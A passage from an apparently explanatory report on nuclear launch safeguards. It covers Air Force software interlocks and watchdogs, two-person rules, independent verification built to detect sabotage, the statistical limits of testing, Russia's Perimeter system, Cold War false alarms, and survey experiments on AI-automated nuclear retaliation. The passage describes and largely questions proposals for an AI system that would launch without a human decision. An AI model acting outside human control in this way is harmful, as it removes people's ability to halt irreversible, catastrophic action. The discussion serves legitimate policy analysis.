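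It has a deadline for doing so. If t(op) is the longest delay that operations can tolerate and t(irr) is the time left before an irreversible harmful event, the software has to detect the fault and respond within the smaller of the two:

t ≤ min(t(op), t(irr))

If operations could tolerate a fault for five seconds but an unwanted release were three seconds away, the software would have three seconds.

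The software that should respond to a failure may itself have failed. If it crashes before passing on the crew's consent to prearm, the weapon's state does not change. If it crashes afterwards, the prearm function is already active, and the crew's withdrawal of consent may not reach the weapon. The U.S. Air Force treats only the second case as a safety concern.

As one remedy, the manual suggests placing a small device between the main processor and the critical function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message, and if the messages stop for a certain time, the device deactivates all critical functions. This makes the arrangement fail-safe, like the dead man's switch on a train. Because the device does only this, engineers can more easily design it to meet the safety requirements, and they have less to prove about the reliability of the larger software.

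For ground-launched missiles, the Department of the Air Force also requires "arm" and "safe" to be separate commands. The absence of one does not count as the other. A missile therefore cannot arm merely because it stops receiving a safing signal, and a missile that receives no "arm" command has not necessarily gone through the steps that make it safe.

### One fault, from detection to safing

Suppose a bomber is on a validly ordered mission. The crew has authorised the weapon and consented to prearming, but the weapon is still on the aircraft. A programming error then freezes the processor that carries commands to the weapon.

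If the program freezes, it stops resetting its watchdog timer, which then runs out and triggers a controlled shutdown. Under the U.S. Air Force rules, the system treats an unrecoverable failure as implied human intent to stop, although nobody in the crew has touched a control. It cancels the critical signals and tries to send a safing command ahead of any other message. It also tries to send a command to close the lock that holds the weapon on the aircraft, even if the lock is expected to close anyway.

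There are further layers in case some of this fails. If the processor cannot send anything, a keep-alive device, if the designers included one, switches off the critical functions. In case the main power source fails too, the Department of the Air Force requires a backup that automatically provides a way to safe the weapon and lock the release system.

The software must report the fault and its response to the crew before anything irreversible can happen. The crew must also get an alert if the system cannot confirm that the weapon is safe. Release remains blocked until the crew re-establishes consent through the proper procedures. If the fault was a failure to keep up with real-time operations, the software also needs a restart. It restarts in a safe state and cannot resume where it stopped, because it has erased the prearm signal.

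The automation has only moved the weapon away from use, but it has interrupted a mission that the president ordered. The U.S. Air Force says that none of the manual's requirements will reduce reliability, which seems too strong. Requirements such as error-correcting memory make the system more dependable, and a processor with an unrecoverable fault might not have delivered the weapon properly anyway. But a fault detector can raise a false alarm, which delays a valid order even though nothing else is wrong.

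### The two-person concept

People who handle nuclear weapons work under a similar rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

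The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set out a two-person rule, which was meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon or a critical component. Units had to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present for any task. Team members needed training and certification under a personnel reliability programme. A unit could depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon, but a war-plan exercise did not count as an emergency. The service merged the document into its general surety instruction in 2020.

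Anyone on the team who noticed a wrong act had to take immediate steps to prevent or stop it, so one person could object even though the work needed two. A second person can also catch problems that software may miss, such as a colleague following the wrong checklist when every code is correct.

Minuteman III missile crews apply the same principle to launch. The U.S. Air Force requires both certified officers on duty in a launch control centre to authenticate an execution order before they begin an enable or launch command. Normally, at least two centres must also monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must begin inhibit procedures immediately. If a launch command comes from only one centre, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives crews elsewhere time to recognise and inhibit it.

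If a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command, staff generally have to lock its safety switch by hand or insert safing pins. The Air Force will therefore usually take a missile out of readiness rather than leave it ready when crews could not stop it. The safety rules apply in both war and peace.

### Outside the Air Force

These rules belong to one service, the U.S. Air Force, and other agencies approve some of the software in its weapon systems. The National Security Agency certifies the codes, keys and algorithms it supplies, and the Department of Energy qualifies software for the equipment it provides. The Air Force does not certify that software again as long as it runs in the environment for which the other agency approved it.

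Much less is public about the US Navy. NPFC's *Nuclear Weapons Systems, Safety, Design, and Evaluation Criteria* (1993) is an inactive handbook for weapon systems under the Naval Air Systems Command. It concerns naval aviation, so it reveals little about the software that controls submarine missiles.

No other nuclear-armed state appears to have published such detailed software rules. Others may well require two human actions to start and only one to stop, but outsiders cannot infer that from the American manuals.

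## Who checks an interlock, and what can the checks prove?

Rules for launch-control software help only if the software follows them. Developers test their own work, but they can overlook the same mistake twice, and a developer who had sabotaged the software would not report it. The U.S. Air Force therefore requires an outside check, called a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, of the most critical software. Its certification standard, MIL-STD-1822A, compares this check to independent verification and validation, a common engineering practice in which a separate team examines a product. The cross-check goes further than most software evaluation because the verifiers consider that a fault may be deliberate.

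### The cross-check, step by step

The Air Force Safety Center decides which software needs a cross-check. Under the U.S. Air Force guidelines, that normally includes any software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal, and any software that shares memory with it.

The program office responsible for the weapon system chooses the verifier with the Safety Center's approval. The verifier must have managerial, financial and technical independence from the developer. The two cannot belong to the same company or government organisation, and if both are government bodies, they cannot share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Members of the verification team sign nondisclosure agreements. The developer may not employ a former member on the same program for three years, or for one software release cycle if that is longer.

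The verifier turns the system's safety rules into objectives, and then into detailed requirements it can check. For example, an objective might be that the software never prearms a weapon by itself, and a detailed requirement might be that no prearm signal exists in memory until an operator acts. The verifier records which requirement each test checks, which makes gaps easier to spot. The Safety Center must approve this plan before the verifier carries it out.

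The verifier also assembles its own tools. It should use the same compiler (the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions) as the developer, but it gets its copy from the original supplier. If someone had tampered with the developer's copy, a verifier who used that copy might reproduce the tampering without noticing.

Verifiers then examine the source code, including code that another program generated. They may consult the developer's documentation but cannot rely on it alone. They also run the software with data that represent real operations, on either production hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation. The Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally adequate for showing compliance, but expects running the software to reveal more anomalies, particularly in complex systems.

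An ordinary test shows that software does what it should. In a cross-check, the verifier must also show that the system performs its authorised functions only when authorised, "and nothing else". This is much harder than testing a finite list of required functions, because the things a system might do by mistake can't all be listed. The verifier must write its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. It must also protect its own work from sabotage, partly by storing code and tools in a system that records who changed what and prevents people from denying their changes.

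Near the end, the verifier should rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the copy the developer delivered. If the two match, the developer has delivered the software the verifier examined.

The verifier sends its report directly to the Safety Center. It also files a discrepancy report for each error it finds. These normally go to the program office, but if an error looks like sabotage, the verifier must report it directly to the Safety Center. The Safety Center or its delegate judges whether each error affects safety. Discrepancy reports should not let the developer work out which test found the error, since a developer who knew the tests could write software to pass them.

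These arrangements make the verifier independent of the developer, but not of the Air Force. The program office that wants the system in service chooses the verifier, and the Safety Center that approves the choice is also part of the Air Force.

### Two lighter checks

The U.S. Air Force has two less demanding checks for software further from the critical signals: Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, and Nuclear Safety Regression Testing.

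| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it should show | The software meets the safety requirements and does nothing else that could violate safety | The software meets the safety requirements | An update has not harmed critical signals |
| Does it look for sabotage? | Yes | No | No |
| Who does it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | Usually the developer |
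| Test procedures | The verifier writes its own to find sabotage and unintended actions | The verifier may use the developer's | The developer's |
| Tools | The verifier gets its own | The verifier gets its own | Shared with the developer |
| Security | Special measures against sabotage of the check | Industry standard | Industry standard |
| Typical use | Software that can affect a critical signal | Software that carries targeting data or passes on critical signals | Updates to other software that interacts with critical software |

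Human involvement can reduce the scrutiny that the guidelines call for. They call for a cross-check if software alone protects the weapon system's security, but only a technical evaluation if the software does so with human interaction.

The Air Force also asks for less scrutiny of some inputs that can only block. Software that provides navigation information normally needs an independent technical evaluation, but it may not need one if the information only prevents launch or release and plays no part in confirming the target location. The program office should still document its reasons for skipping the evaluation. The lighter scrutiny fits the logic of interlocks, because an error in such an input can only cause a false block.

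A check applies only to the software the verifier examined. If the program office moves the software to a different processor or rebuilds it with changed tools, the guidelines call for another check of the same type, focused on the effects of the change. When the developer changes software that has passed a cross-check, the new cross-check must also cover the components that interact with it.

### Safety study groups

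Software can meet all its requirements and still be part of an unsafe weapon system. Crews may misunderstand a procedure, for example, or a storage site may expose weapons to hazards the designers did not expect. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) assigns the check of the weapon system as a whole to a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group. The military service responsible for the system convenes a new group for each study and disbands it after accepting its report.

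Members come from the military services, Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Department of Energy. This mix reflects the division of work, in which the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration designs and produces the weapons and shares responsibility with the Department of Defense for the connection between weapon and delivery system. Members need extensive experience with nuclear weapons but cannot have been directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system under study.

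A group may study a weapon system while it is still a design, and again before it enters service. The Department of Defense then requires an operational review by the second year of service and at least every five years after that. The group reviews accidents, inspection results and unfinished repairs, and watches crews work, with training weapons where possible. It also examines how units check that a nuclear order is authentic. The military service can convene a special study at any time, such as after an accident or a modification.

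The group decides whether the system meets the four surety standards. If the system fails to meet them, or the group cannot verify that it does, the group may propose new restrictions. It may also draft rules that let the system keep operating "with an identified vulnerability" while making it as safe as operational needs allow. If conditions are hazardous, the chair may recommend stopping operations immediately.

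A study group can only make recommendations. The service may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves the safety rules. However, the process makes dissent hard to hide. Members who disagree sign a minority opinion, which goes into the report, and after the members have signed, nobody may change the report except to correct administrative errors. If the service disagrees with the group about whether the system meets the standards, it must explain the disagreement in its own report.

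The standards are changing. The fourth standard used to require "adequate security". In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), it covers unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon. According to the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the aim was to integrate cybersecurity into managing nuclear risks. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the military services have revised their detailed rules.

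### Analysing how a launch could go wrong

Study groups also use two analyses of how a wrongful launch might happen. One, the unauthorised launch analysis, covers deliberate acts. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a manual since replaced, defined an unauthorised launch as the deliberate launch or release of a weapon before the execution of an emergency war order. Analysts examine the missile or bomb, together with its launch platform, control equipment and support systems, for human actions that could affect the safeguards.

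An inadvertent launch analysis is about accidents. Analysts usually start with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the unwanted event to the combinations of faults and errors that could produce it. The branches meet at AND and OR gates. Suppose that an accidental launch requires either a fault C, or faults A and B together. If the faults are independent and rare, the probability is approximately:

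P(launch) ≈ P(C) + P(A) × P(B)

If A and B each have a one in a thousand chance of happening, together they contribute one in a million. If C has a one in 10,000 chance, it contributes a hundred times as much, so engineers should deal with it first. A fault tree can therefore be useful even when its numbers are rough, but it omits any combination the analysts did not think of.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that neither analysis can show that the chance of a wrongful launch is zero. The purpose is to make that chance as small as possible. Study groups see the results, but access to the unauthorised launch analyses is strictly limited because they describe weaknesses.

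Unauthorised launch studies can be less independent than a software cross-check. An instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2019) governs these studies. Under the service's surety programme, the managers who buy or modify a weapon system perform them with the Safety Center's support. These managers know the system well but have an interest in a favourable result. A study group that had no part in building the system later reviews their work, which reduces the risk of bias but may not remove it.

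### How much testing would be enough?

A test can reveal a fault, but a series of successful tests says less about rare faults than people might expect. Suppose that engineers test a part N times under realistic conditions and it never fails. If each trial has a probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

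(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If the true failure probability were above 3/N, fewer than one in 20 series of N tests would finish without a failure. Engineers who want to claim a failure probability below p therefore need about 3/p tests without a failure.

| Failure probability claimed | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
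| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/N, so a claim of one in a million would then need about 4.7 million trials.

The last column understates how hard direct testing would be. The US goal of one in a billion for a detonation in normal conditions applies to a weapon's whole lifetime, so a direct test would need 3 billion weapon lifetimes. For accidents, each trial would be a crash or a fire that might destroy the hardware. Accident conditions also combine in ways that are hard to reproduce. In 1996 the Department of Defense wrote that it had not extensively tested the combined effects of abnormal environments, such as a fire after an impact. In the 2014 manual, the department says only that such combinations "may not have been tested extensively".

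Repeating a software test a million times may add almost no evidence, because the same program given the same inputs in the same state normally does the same thing. The inputs have to vary as they would in real use, and nobody has much data on the inputs that a nuclear launch system would receive in a war. Changing the software also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new version may contain new faults.

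Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the very low failure rates demanded of life-critical software. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, for example, would take far longer than any project lasts. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if the only evidence is that a program has run for some period without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. Ten years of faultless operation would therefore give about even odds of another ten, far less assurance than a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires.

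Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practices, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. All of it can justify more confidence, but they did not think it could close such a large gap. For instance, a proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong.

### Testing the parts separately

Designers try to avoid the problem by combining parts that need much less testing. To meet a goal of one in a million, two independent parts, such as a warhead's stronglinks, each need to achieve only one in a thousand. Testing each part 3,000 times takes 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. (The confidence is slightly lower, at about 90%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.)

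This saving holds only if the two parts fail independently, and testing them separately cannot show that they do. A shared weakness that defeated both parts once in 100,000 trials would probably not appear in those 6,000 tests, but would make the pair at least ten times worse than the goal. To rule it out by testing alone, engineers would have to test the two parts together about 3 million times, which is what they wanted to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to combining several versions of a program, because the separate teams writing them may make the same mistake.

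Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from how the parts work. The two stronglinks can fail together in only a few ways, which engineers can examine directly. The argument is weaker for two programs written from one specification. The U.S. Air Force encourages designers to keep software components in separate memory, for example on separate processors, so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other, but this does not help if both components contain the same error.

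A successful cross-check is good evidence that software meets its requirements and that a determined search found no sabotage, but it does not show that the software will fail less than once in a billion uses. The U.S. Air Force risk scale runs from one in ten down to one in a trillion, but a system that fully complies with the design criteria needs no further risk assessment. Compliance is therefore the practical standard for most software, which seems sensible because testing provides little evidence about such small probabilities. The smallest figures on the scale have to come from models that combine estimates for many parts, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that those parts fail independently.

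### Fail-safe reviews

Verifiers and study groups compare a weapon system with existing standards, none of which covers a launch that a president validly orders because of a false warning. In a fail-safe review, reviewers can examine the whole system, including warning and command, and judge whether the standards themselves are adequate.

The United States held such a review in the early 1990s. Concerned about accidents, the government had already taken short-range attack missiles off its alert bombers and modified some nuclear artillery shells. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, chaired the Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction, which had working groups on security, technology and risk reduction. *Summary of the Final Report* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the committee's 1992 report. The committee found that a massive surprise attack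 on the United States had become very unlikely, and it saw the spread of nuclear weapons and growing unpredictability as the main dangers.

Five study groups also contributed. According to the Korean edition of NTI's summary, they covered policy and requirements, weapon systems, nuclear command and control, options for destroying weapons remotely, and devices for positive control. Remote destruction would be an unusual interlock because it could stop a missile after launch. The government has released only a redacted final report, and much of the review remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well the committee thought the interlocks worked overall.

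Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz, who co-chair NTI, began calling for a new review in early 2020. One reason, according to NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022), was that cyber threats had created new risks for nuclear systems. In 2022, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, Congress required a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The review was meant to find ways to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. NTI wanted it to be independent, with substantial input from scientists and the private sector as well as government experts. The results do not appear to be public.

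The review's mandate included reliability, so it could have favoured loosening some interlocks as well as tightening others. Without a published report, nobody outside government can know which changes it favoured.

NTI has also challenged other nuclear powers to review their own systems. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), the European Leadership Network's commentary on the July 2026 Rome Declaration, likewise recommends that states review their systems as they introduce AI. Each state would test whether its safeguards still work, whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, and whether humans can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changed.

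A secret review can still make weapons safer, since the people who run them can act on the findings. It does less to reassure rivals, who have to take the government's word that the review was thorough. Governments could publish who carried out a review and what questions it covered without revealing any weaknesses, as the United States has done for the 1992 committee.

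## Which systems automate steps towards nuclear use, and why do some want more?

The best-known system that automates steps towards nuclear use is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s, and Russia reportedly still operates it. The United States had rockets that did part of the same job, and nuclear-armed defences whose computers directed the weapons after people had allowed them to fire. There is no good public evidence that any state has deployed a system that could launch a nuclear attack on another country without a human decision at the time.

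### How Perimeter works

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and journalists. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, warns that official sources disclose almost nothing about how it works and that much of the other available information is rumour. In 2011, however, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system existed and was on duty.

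Perimeter is a backup in case an attack destroys Russia's normal command network and the people who use it. In that network, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can send a permission code to the missile forces. According to Ryabikhin, the forces need the code from at least two of the three.

The published accounts broadly agree on five steps:

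1. **Activation.** Leaders switch the system on in a crisis. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* cites the journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), who wrote that "higher authority" would do this if it feared a nuclear attack was under way.
2. **Detection.** Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*.
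3. **Loss of contact.** The system checks its links to the leadership and waits a fixed time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If no signal comes, authority to launch passes to a small crew on duty in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** The crew launches rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, they broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles in silos and on submarines.

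Nicholas Thompson described a further safeguard in a 2009 *Wired* article based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. If the links to the General Staff still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut itself down. Anyone still alive at headquarters could then give the launch order in the usual way.

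Let H be an order through the normal chain, A the activation, E a detected explosion, S silence from headquarters and C the crew's decision. A launch then requires:

H OR (A AND E AND S AND C)

Inside the brackets, each condition works like an interlock. But the OR creates a second route to launch that needs no order from the leadership at the time, which is why the system is fail-deadly. (Whether handing authority to a person should count as initiating automation is a question for the next section.)

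E and S are also less independent than they look. A single warhead that hit Moscow, even one fired by accident, could satisfy both by setting off the sensors and cutting the links to headquarters, much as one event satisfied several conditions in the arming sequence at Goldsboro. The only remaining conditions would be the earlier decision to activate the system and the crew's judgement.

### How automatic is it?

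Some accounts of Perimeter don't mention a human crew. The Moscow Times (2020) cited reports of a system that would automatically trigger launches of intercontinental missiles. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central component runs on artificial intelligence software.

Former Soviet insiders have also contradicted one another. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed many of them for a Pentagon-funded study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the missile forces, described a system that sensors could trigger even if the whole leadership was dead. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said he and his colleagues had proposed a fully automatic system but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it. Hoffman also concluded that Soviet planners had considered a version without people and decided against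 it.

The accounts of a crewed system are stronger. Yarynich had first-hand knowledge and consistently said that officers in the bunker made the last decision. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also describes a crewed system. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who brought the system to wide attention in the *New York Times* in 1993, called it a doomsday machine, but the automation he stressed came at the end of the process, when signals from the command rockets could fire missiles without local crews.

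Some of the disagreement may arise because machines carry out steps both before and after the bunker crew decides. A missile in a distant silo could therefore launch "automatically" even though an officer elsewhere had made the decision. Ryabikhin likewise writes that Russia could launch a strike after the personnel at its missile units had died.

The evidence for a crew mostly concerns the original design. Warrior Maven quotes a Russian general, Viktor Yesin, as saying that Perimeter still works and has "even been improved", but how it was improved is not public. It is also unclear how much the crew could contribute. They would be underground, cut off from their commanders, and dependent on the system for news that their country had been attacked, so they might have little basis for disagreeing with it.

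### The American communications rockets

From 1963 to 1991, the U.S. Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System also used rockets to broadcast launch orders. It began with small Blue Scout rockets in Nebraska and later used Minuteman missiles in Missouri, with radio transmitters in place of their warheads.

Strategic Air Command then controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles. If an attack had cut ordinary communications, the command would have ordered a missile crew to use the system. The crew would have recorded an emergency action message and launched the rocket, which would have repeated the message to any forces in range of its signal. Crews who received the message would still have had to check that it was authentic and carry it out themselves.

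Both countries' systems used rockets to relay orders when other links had failed, but the American system had no equivalent of steps 2 to 4. No sensor or timer could help start it. If contact with Washington had been lost, the rockets would have stayed in their silos until someone with authority ordered their use.

### Nuclear-armed defences

During the Cold War the United States also put nuclear warheads on weapons meant to destroy incoming bombers and missiles. These engagements were too fast for people to steer the weapons, so computers did more of the steering.

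| System | What started it | What machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter (Soviet Union) | Activation, then explosions and silence | Passed authority to the crew; relayed the order to missiles | Switched the system on; decided whether to launch |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System (US) | An order from Strategic Air Command | Broadcast the recorded message | Recorded the message, launched the rocket and acted on the order |
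| Nike Hercules (US anti-aircraft missile) | An officer's command to fire | Calculated the meeting point, steered the missile and sent the signal to detonate | Identified the target and ordered the launch |
| BOMARC (US pilotless interceptor) | Human approval to launch | Guided it towards the target from a central air-defence computer | Chose to engage and approved the launch |
| Safeguard (US missile defence) | Human release of the nuclear interceptors | Tracked warheads, assigned interceptors and guided them | Enabled the system to fire; could hold fire |

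In the Nike Hercules system, a human decision led directly to each launch. An officer ordered one missile to fire at one target, and the computer carried out the order. Similarly, a bomber's computer may release a weapon at the right point after its crew has consented.

Safeguard's short-range interceptor had only seconds to reach a warhead, so nobody could have approved each shot. Instead, a person would have given permission for a whole engagement, and software would then have selected the targets. That permission would also have covered a launch at a harmless object that the software mistook for a warhead. Safeguard became fully operational in 1975, but the Army shut it down within months, and it never faced a real attack.

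In the 1980s, the United States planned new missile defences under the Strategic Defense Initiative. Depp and Scharre write that Congress then passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". That wording allows one decision to cover many shots.

A defensive launch is less dangerous than a strike on another country, since the warhead explodes high in the air and often over the defender's own territory. It would still cause a nuclear explosion during a crisis, which an opponent might misread.

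### Three false alarms

Three incidents between 1979 and 1983 show how much the choice of trigger matters.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from an exercise into the live warning system. The Air Force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, staff checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

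On 3 June 1980, displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing for no apparent reason. Bomber crews started their engines. Investigators traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in the equipment that sent warning messages from NORAD to other command posts. Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described both incidents in a report to the US Senate later that year.

The 1983 alarm, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false, came from a sensor error. Soviet satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

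| False alarm | Attack on a command display? | Attack seen by two kinds of sensor? | Nuclear explosions detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes | No | No |
| June 1980 | Yes | No | No |
| September 1983 | Yes | No | No |

An automated launch-on-warning system that took its signal from the displays would have launched all three times. A system that also required satellites and radar to agree should not have launched, provided it read the sensors directly. An exercise can simulate satellite and radar reports together, so a system that got those reports through another computer might have found that they agreed.

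A trigger that requires detected explosions would not have responded to any of these alarms. A leader who believed one of them might have activated Perimeter, but without an explosion the sequence would have stopped there. This is an advantage over launch on warning, but it means a country has to absorb the first strike. Yesin acknowledged that Russia could then launch only the missiles that had survived.

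Detected explosions can also be misleading. They might come from an accident with one of the country's own weapons, a terrorist's bomb or a single missile fired without authorization, none of which would justify the full-scale retaliation that Perimeter is meant to guarantee.

Automating a warning system can weaken the human check even if launch is not automated. Podvig (2002) writes that only the United States and the Soviet Union deployed early-warning systems and gave them a prominent role in nuclear planning. According to Ryabikhin, Soviet designers planned a visual channel so that an operator could help assess satellite warnings, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be under emotional strain. The system then issued warnings automatically, and the operator could only use a separate channel to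 argue that a warning was wrong. If it already worked this way in 1983, Petrov could dispute the alarm but could not stop it from being issued.

### The case for automated retaliation

Supporters of automated retaliation fear decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can respond. They argue that a rival who thinks such an attack would succeed has a reason to try it, and that automation would remove this reason because retaliation would follow anyway.

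Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. They wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). The system would detect an attack and direct the country's forces according to responses chosen in advance.

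These two concerns can lead to very different designs. A system designed in case leaders die before giving an order can wait until it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. But if the worry is that the weapons themselves will not survive, the system has to act before the first warhead lands, which means relying on the kind of warning that proved false in 1979, 1980 and 1983. People who support a "dead hand" on grounds of speed may therefore be supporting automated launch on warning.

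Perimeter was supposed to slow decisions down. Depp and Scharre explain that Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Yarynich gave Thompson a similar explanation. This may be the best argument for the system, although it depends on leaders trusting the machine enough to wait.

The other main argument for automation is that it can make a commitment to retaliate credible. A threat of nuclear retaliation may be hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could instead make a "threat that leaves something to chance", by taking steps that raise the risk of war rather than promising to start one. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers roped together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump,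 but he can move closer to the edge. Automation takes the idea further, because a computer will carry out its instructions whatever the consequences.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to cross a rival's red line. It would gain G by crossing and suffer harm P in a nuclear attack. Let c be the chance of an attack if it crosses the line and a the chance of an attack if it does not. It does better to stay back when:

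(c − a) × P > G

Automation is meant to make a launch more likely if an opponent crosses the line, but it may also make one more likely if nobody does, because a machine can fire by mistake. If both chances rise equally, the threat is no stronger than before and the world is more dangerous. The exception is when the state making the threat would switch the system off once its opponent gave way, because the risk of an accident then gives the opponent a reason to end the crisis quickly.

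Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine was a computer that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a specified attack. It would be frightening, persuasive and almost certain to act, which he considered useful qualities in a deterrent. But nobody could control it once it had started, and a single failure would kill everyone. Kahn therefore thought it unacceptable, and he used it to question how far deterrence should depend on automatic destruction.

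A commitment also has to be public to influence anyone. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, so it can hardly have built the system mainly to convince Washington.

### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, the decision to launch stayed with Putin. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

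| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 3 (October 2024) | 117 members of parliament | No significant difference (about 39% in both) | 9 points higher with automation |

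In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because participants read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study left that sentence out, and the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

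The result for members of parliament is the most relevant to policy and the least certain. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. Automation did not make these politicians think a launch was more likely, although that was the expected reason for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two untested explanations. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or they may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters.

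The public's fear of accidents complicates the argument further. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken Russian launch by over 13 points, even if NATO stayed behind the line. In the notation above, a rose about as much as c, so the gap between them barely changed. People were still more inclined to back down, perhaps because they reacted to the overall danger instead of comparing the two risks. Members of parliament saw no significant difference in accident risk.

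Automation also mattered less than making the threat explicit. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz found that 35% of participants thought a Russian launch was more likely than not after a vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

The experiments concerned an aggressor trying to keep what it had seized, so they did not test whether a dead hand would deter a surprise attack on its owner. They also told participants that the system was real, so they did not show whether a government could convince its rivals of that. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a government could bluff, and that rivals could hardly verify its claim because it would not share the system's code. The paper calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and advises NATO countries against building such systems.

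*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports another experiment, a set of crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. What players knew about a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the games varied AI across the rival's whole security system, not control over a nuclear launch specifically.

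### What players did when their command system was vulnerable

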